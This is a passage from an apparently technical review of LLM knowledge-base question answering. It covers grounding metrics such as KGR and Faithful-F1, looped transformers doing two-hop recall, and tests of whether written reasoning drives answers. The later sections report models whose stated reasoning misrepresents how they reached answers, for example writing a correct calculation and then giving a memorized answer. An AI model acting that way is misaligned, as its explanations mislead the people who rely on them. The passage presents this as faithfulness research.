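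The gradients help only a little. NeuroSymActive scored 87.1 on WebQuestionsSP, compared with 85.3 with hard choices and an approximate gradient, and 84.8 with reinforcement learning. Human answers made a larger difference, since NeuroSymActive used an average of at least 1.2 per question to reach 87.1 and scored 80.9 without any. LightPROF, which uses the same LLM and no human answers, scored 83.8.

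The symbolic layer also doesn't control the LLM's final answer. In 26% of NeuroSymActive's errors on WebQuestionsSP, the LLM received a correct path but still wrote a wrong answer. When asked who directed the sequel to *The Matrix*, for example, it named the Wachowskis and added James Cameron. Someone checking the rules and the path could find nothing wrong with either. The vectors that the LLM received wouldn't help explain the error, because they don't correspond to words.

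### Answers from the KB and answers from memory

Some LLMs do well on these questions without a KB. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo alone scored 62.7 on WebQuestionsSP, above the 52.7 of the 2020 reified KB model. The paper's Hits@1 metric is more lenient, since it counts a question as correct if any predicted answer is right. Even so, a high score from a system that combines an LLM with a KB is weak evidence that the KB supplied the answers.

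Liu and colleagues designed a system that relies less on the LLM's memory, and a way to measure how much any system relies on it. Their example question is "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Systems that explore entity by entity keep only a few candidates at each hop. With a limit of three, such a system drops 94 of the 97 winning actors, along with every director who worked only with those 94. The LLM must then decide from memory which of the remaining directors are American, and it may wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British.

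In their system, CCoR (compositional chain-of-relations), the LLM chooses only relations. One chain leads from the award to its winners and then to the directors they worked with. At each hop, the database follows the relation from every entity in the current set, as in relation-set following. A second chain leads from the directors to their nationality, and the database keeps only the American directors. If the LLM can't build the second chain, it filters the candidates from memory. If it can't build the first, it answers the question from memory.

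The Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR) gives each answer a weight according to its origin:

- 1 if it comes entirely from executing queries on the KB
- 0.5 if the KB supplies intermediate results, such as a list of candidates, and the LLM settles the answer using its own knowledge
- 0 if it comes from the LLM's memory alone

KGR is the average of these weights over all questions, whether the system answered them correctly or not. Faithful-F1 is KGR multiplied by the ordinary F1 score. The table gives percentages for systems that use GPT-4.1-mini. Liu and colleagues reran ToG and PoG, which both explore entity by entity.

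| System | WebQuestionsSP: F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 | ComplexWebQuestions: F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, with written steps | 46.4 | 0 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ToG | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| PoG | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

Without CCoR's second chain, the LLM has to apply the conditions from memory. KGR on ComplexWebQuestions then falls from 69.1 to 49.8, while F1 falls only from 57.8 to 52.0, because the LLM's memory made up for much of the missing chain. A separate measure is useful because F1 alone would show only a modest loss of accuracy and hide the large change in where the answers came from.

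A stronger LLM also made CCoR rely more on the KB. On 500 questions with explicit conditions, switching from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini raised KGR from 61.9 to 77.3, while Hits@1 rose only from 68.4 to 70.2.

Faithful-F1 is harder to interpret because it multiplies two averages, KGR and F1. Suppose a system answers 50 of 100 questions from the KB and 50 from memory. KGR and F1 are both 50%, and Faithful-F1 is 25%, whether only the answers from memory are right or only those from the KB are. But the share of answers that are both right and grounded is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second. Averaging each question's weight times its own F1 would give these values.

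KGR shows where an answer came from, but not why the LLM chose the path. An LLM that recalls "Travolta" could pick the path *wrote*, *stars* because it leads to him, even if that path doesn't match the question, and the answer would still get a weight of 1. A high KGR is therefore better evidence that answers follow from the KB's stored triples than that the paths are faithful explanations.

*Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared reference paths with those of three small networks that walk through a KB or write out a path. Unlike LLMs, these networks have no large store of world knowledge. On Kinship, a KB of 24 people in two families, MultiHopKG ranked the right person first for 91.8% of the questions, but the F1 overlap between its relations and the reference relations was only 0.273, barely above the 0.259 of a random walk. SQUIRE found the right person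 far less often (40.9%), but its overlap was 0.605.

A path with low overlap can still be right, since *father* followed by *wife* often leads to the same person as *mother*. But when Hernandez and colleagues reworded the Kinship questions, MultiHopKG's Hits@1 fell to 23.2%, so it had not learned to handle the questions reliably. Hits@1 and overlap agreed better on a larger KB built from Wikidata, where MINERVA scored 88.0% with an overlap of 0.825 on questions with a single answer.

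### Two hops inside the weights

If an LLM can recall so many facts, it might also combine them without a KB. Suppose a model has learned that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol. To name the wife of Alice's son in one step, it has to identify Bob, the bridge entity, internally and then recall who his wife is.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, from scratch on artificial facts. They built two KBs, A and B, with the same 50 relations but different entities. Each had 500 entities and 5,000 facts, which form 50,000 two-hop chains. They trained the models on all 10,000 facts and on 10,000 two-hop questions about A, then tested them on 2,000 new two-hop questions about each KB. Before the test, the models had seen every fact in B but no question that combined two of them.

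| Model | New questions about A | Questions about B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Below 20% | About 0% |
| Looped transformer | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| Looped transformer, corrected between hops | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Earlier work traced an ordinary transformer's failure on two-hop questions to which layers store the facts. The early layers identify Bob, so the later layers need the fact about his wife, but training on single facts does little to make the model store that fact there. A looped transformer runs the same layers twice, so both hops can use the same stored facts. This looped model recalled all 10,000 single facts in one pass, yet failed on most questions about B.

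The remaining problem was how the first hop passed on its result. After the first pass, the model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1, but the vector that entered the second pass pointed in a rather different direction from the entity's usual vector. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.33 on A and 0.27 on B. When Fu, Guo and colleagues mixed in the usual vector of the most probable entity at about half strength, accuracy on both KBs approached 100% without further training. Mixing in just 10% raised accuracy on B from 8.3% to 25.9%.

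Errors that build up over several hops in KB embeddings have a similar cause. Relation-set following would answer all of these questions if it had the triples and the relation path. DiscoLoop, a model that adds a weighted average of the usual vectors between passes, also came close to 100% on both KBs. It scored around 95% on questions about B in an English version of the task.

These results don't show that a large commercial LLM would fail on the same scale, because the test models were small and couldn't write down intermediate steps. An LLM that writes "Alice's son is Bob" reads "Bob" back as an ordinary token, so the next step also has a clean starting point.

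### Running the written reasoning

A language model's written steps are useful as an explanation only if they influenced its answer. One way to test this is to carry out the steps separately and compare the result with the model's answer.

In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to solve problems and write its reasoning as a list of operations, without intermediate numbers or the final answer. A second copy of the model then carried out the steps without seeing the question, using tools for arithmetic and rule matching. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the second copy recovered 98.1% of the originally correct answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, it recovered only 38.5%.

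The other 61.5% of the explanations weren't necessarily false. A step such as "find the director of this film" can't be carried out without the relevant fact, and the test deliberately blocked outside knowledge. It measured whether the steps were sufficient on their own, not whether they caused the answer. The HotpotQA result also comes from a fairly small sample, since the model answered only 15% to 32% of 200 questions correctly, depending on which of four prompting methods Yang used. With a relation path, the KB supplies the facts that the steps leave out.

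In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a graph of calculations that a program can execute, then states its own answer. One test changed the meanings of +, −, × and ÷ in familiar arithmetic problems and included the new definitions in the prompt. After training, the graphs that Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, wrote gave the right result 44.29% of the time. Its stated answers were right 0.20% of the time, but 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems. The model often wrote a correct calculation and then stated an answer it had memorized.

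ProofWriter, another of their datasets, is closer to KB questions. A model receives facts and rules, some of them irrelevant, and has to decide whether a statement is true. The researchers first checked whether the stated answer agreed with the model's graph. They then edited the graph, gave it back to the model and checked whether the new answer followed the edit. After training with rewards for the graph and for agreement between graph and answer, four small LLMs passed both checks in 52.4% of cases on average, with large differences between them. The average without training was 28.8%. Measuring accuracy did little to reveal these failures, because executed graphs and stated answers differed in accuracy by only 3.5 points after training.

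A KB makes both tests easy to adapt. Researchers could replace the stored cast of Pulp Fiction with invented names and ask who acted in it. An LLM that still answers "Travolta" is relying on memory. Researchers could also change *directed* to *wrote* in the path, which should add Christian Slater to the actors in Tarantino's films if the KB includes True Romance. CCoR passes both tests by design whenever the database produces the final answer. RoG, GCR, KG-Reasoner and NeuroSymActive could fail either one, because an LLM writes their answers.
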